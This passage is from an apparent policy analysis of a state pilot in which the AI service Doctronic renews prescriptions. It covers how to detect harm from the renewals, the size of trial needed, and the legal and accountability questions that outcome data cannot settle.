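Outcome data could show how often AI renewals hurt people, if someone looks for the harm. Doctronic must currently report any bad outcome it learns of, but a patient who goes to hospital with a bleed may not think to tell the company that renewed her blood thinner. The state would learn more by linking renewals to hospital records, with patients' consent.

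If one in 1,000 patients suffered serious harm after an ordinary renewal and the AI doubled that rate, a trial would need about 23,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A trial of that size could also measure whether easier renewals help patients keep taking their medicines. After three months, the state had no robust evidence of this benefit.

The same approach could settle much of the dispute over health records. Option B will show why patients decline to share their records, but not how useful the records are, because people who share them may be healthier or better organised than those who don't. For drugs in the middle of the risk range, the state could randomly decide which requests require a record and then compare the results.

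No amount of such data would settle how large a loss to assign to a death, how many patients would need to gain easier access to justify one more serious bleed, or whether the state should have consulted the licensing board before waiving a licensing law. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law doesn't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it won't intervene. The agency could change that position even if the AI's results stayed the same.

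It would also be unclear whom a patient injured by an AI renewal could hold to account, even if five years of data showed that AI renewals did less harm than ordinary ones. Only a court, a legislature or a clear contract could settle who is responsible.
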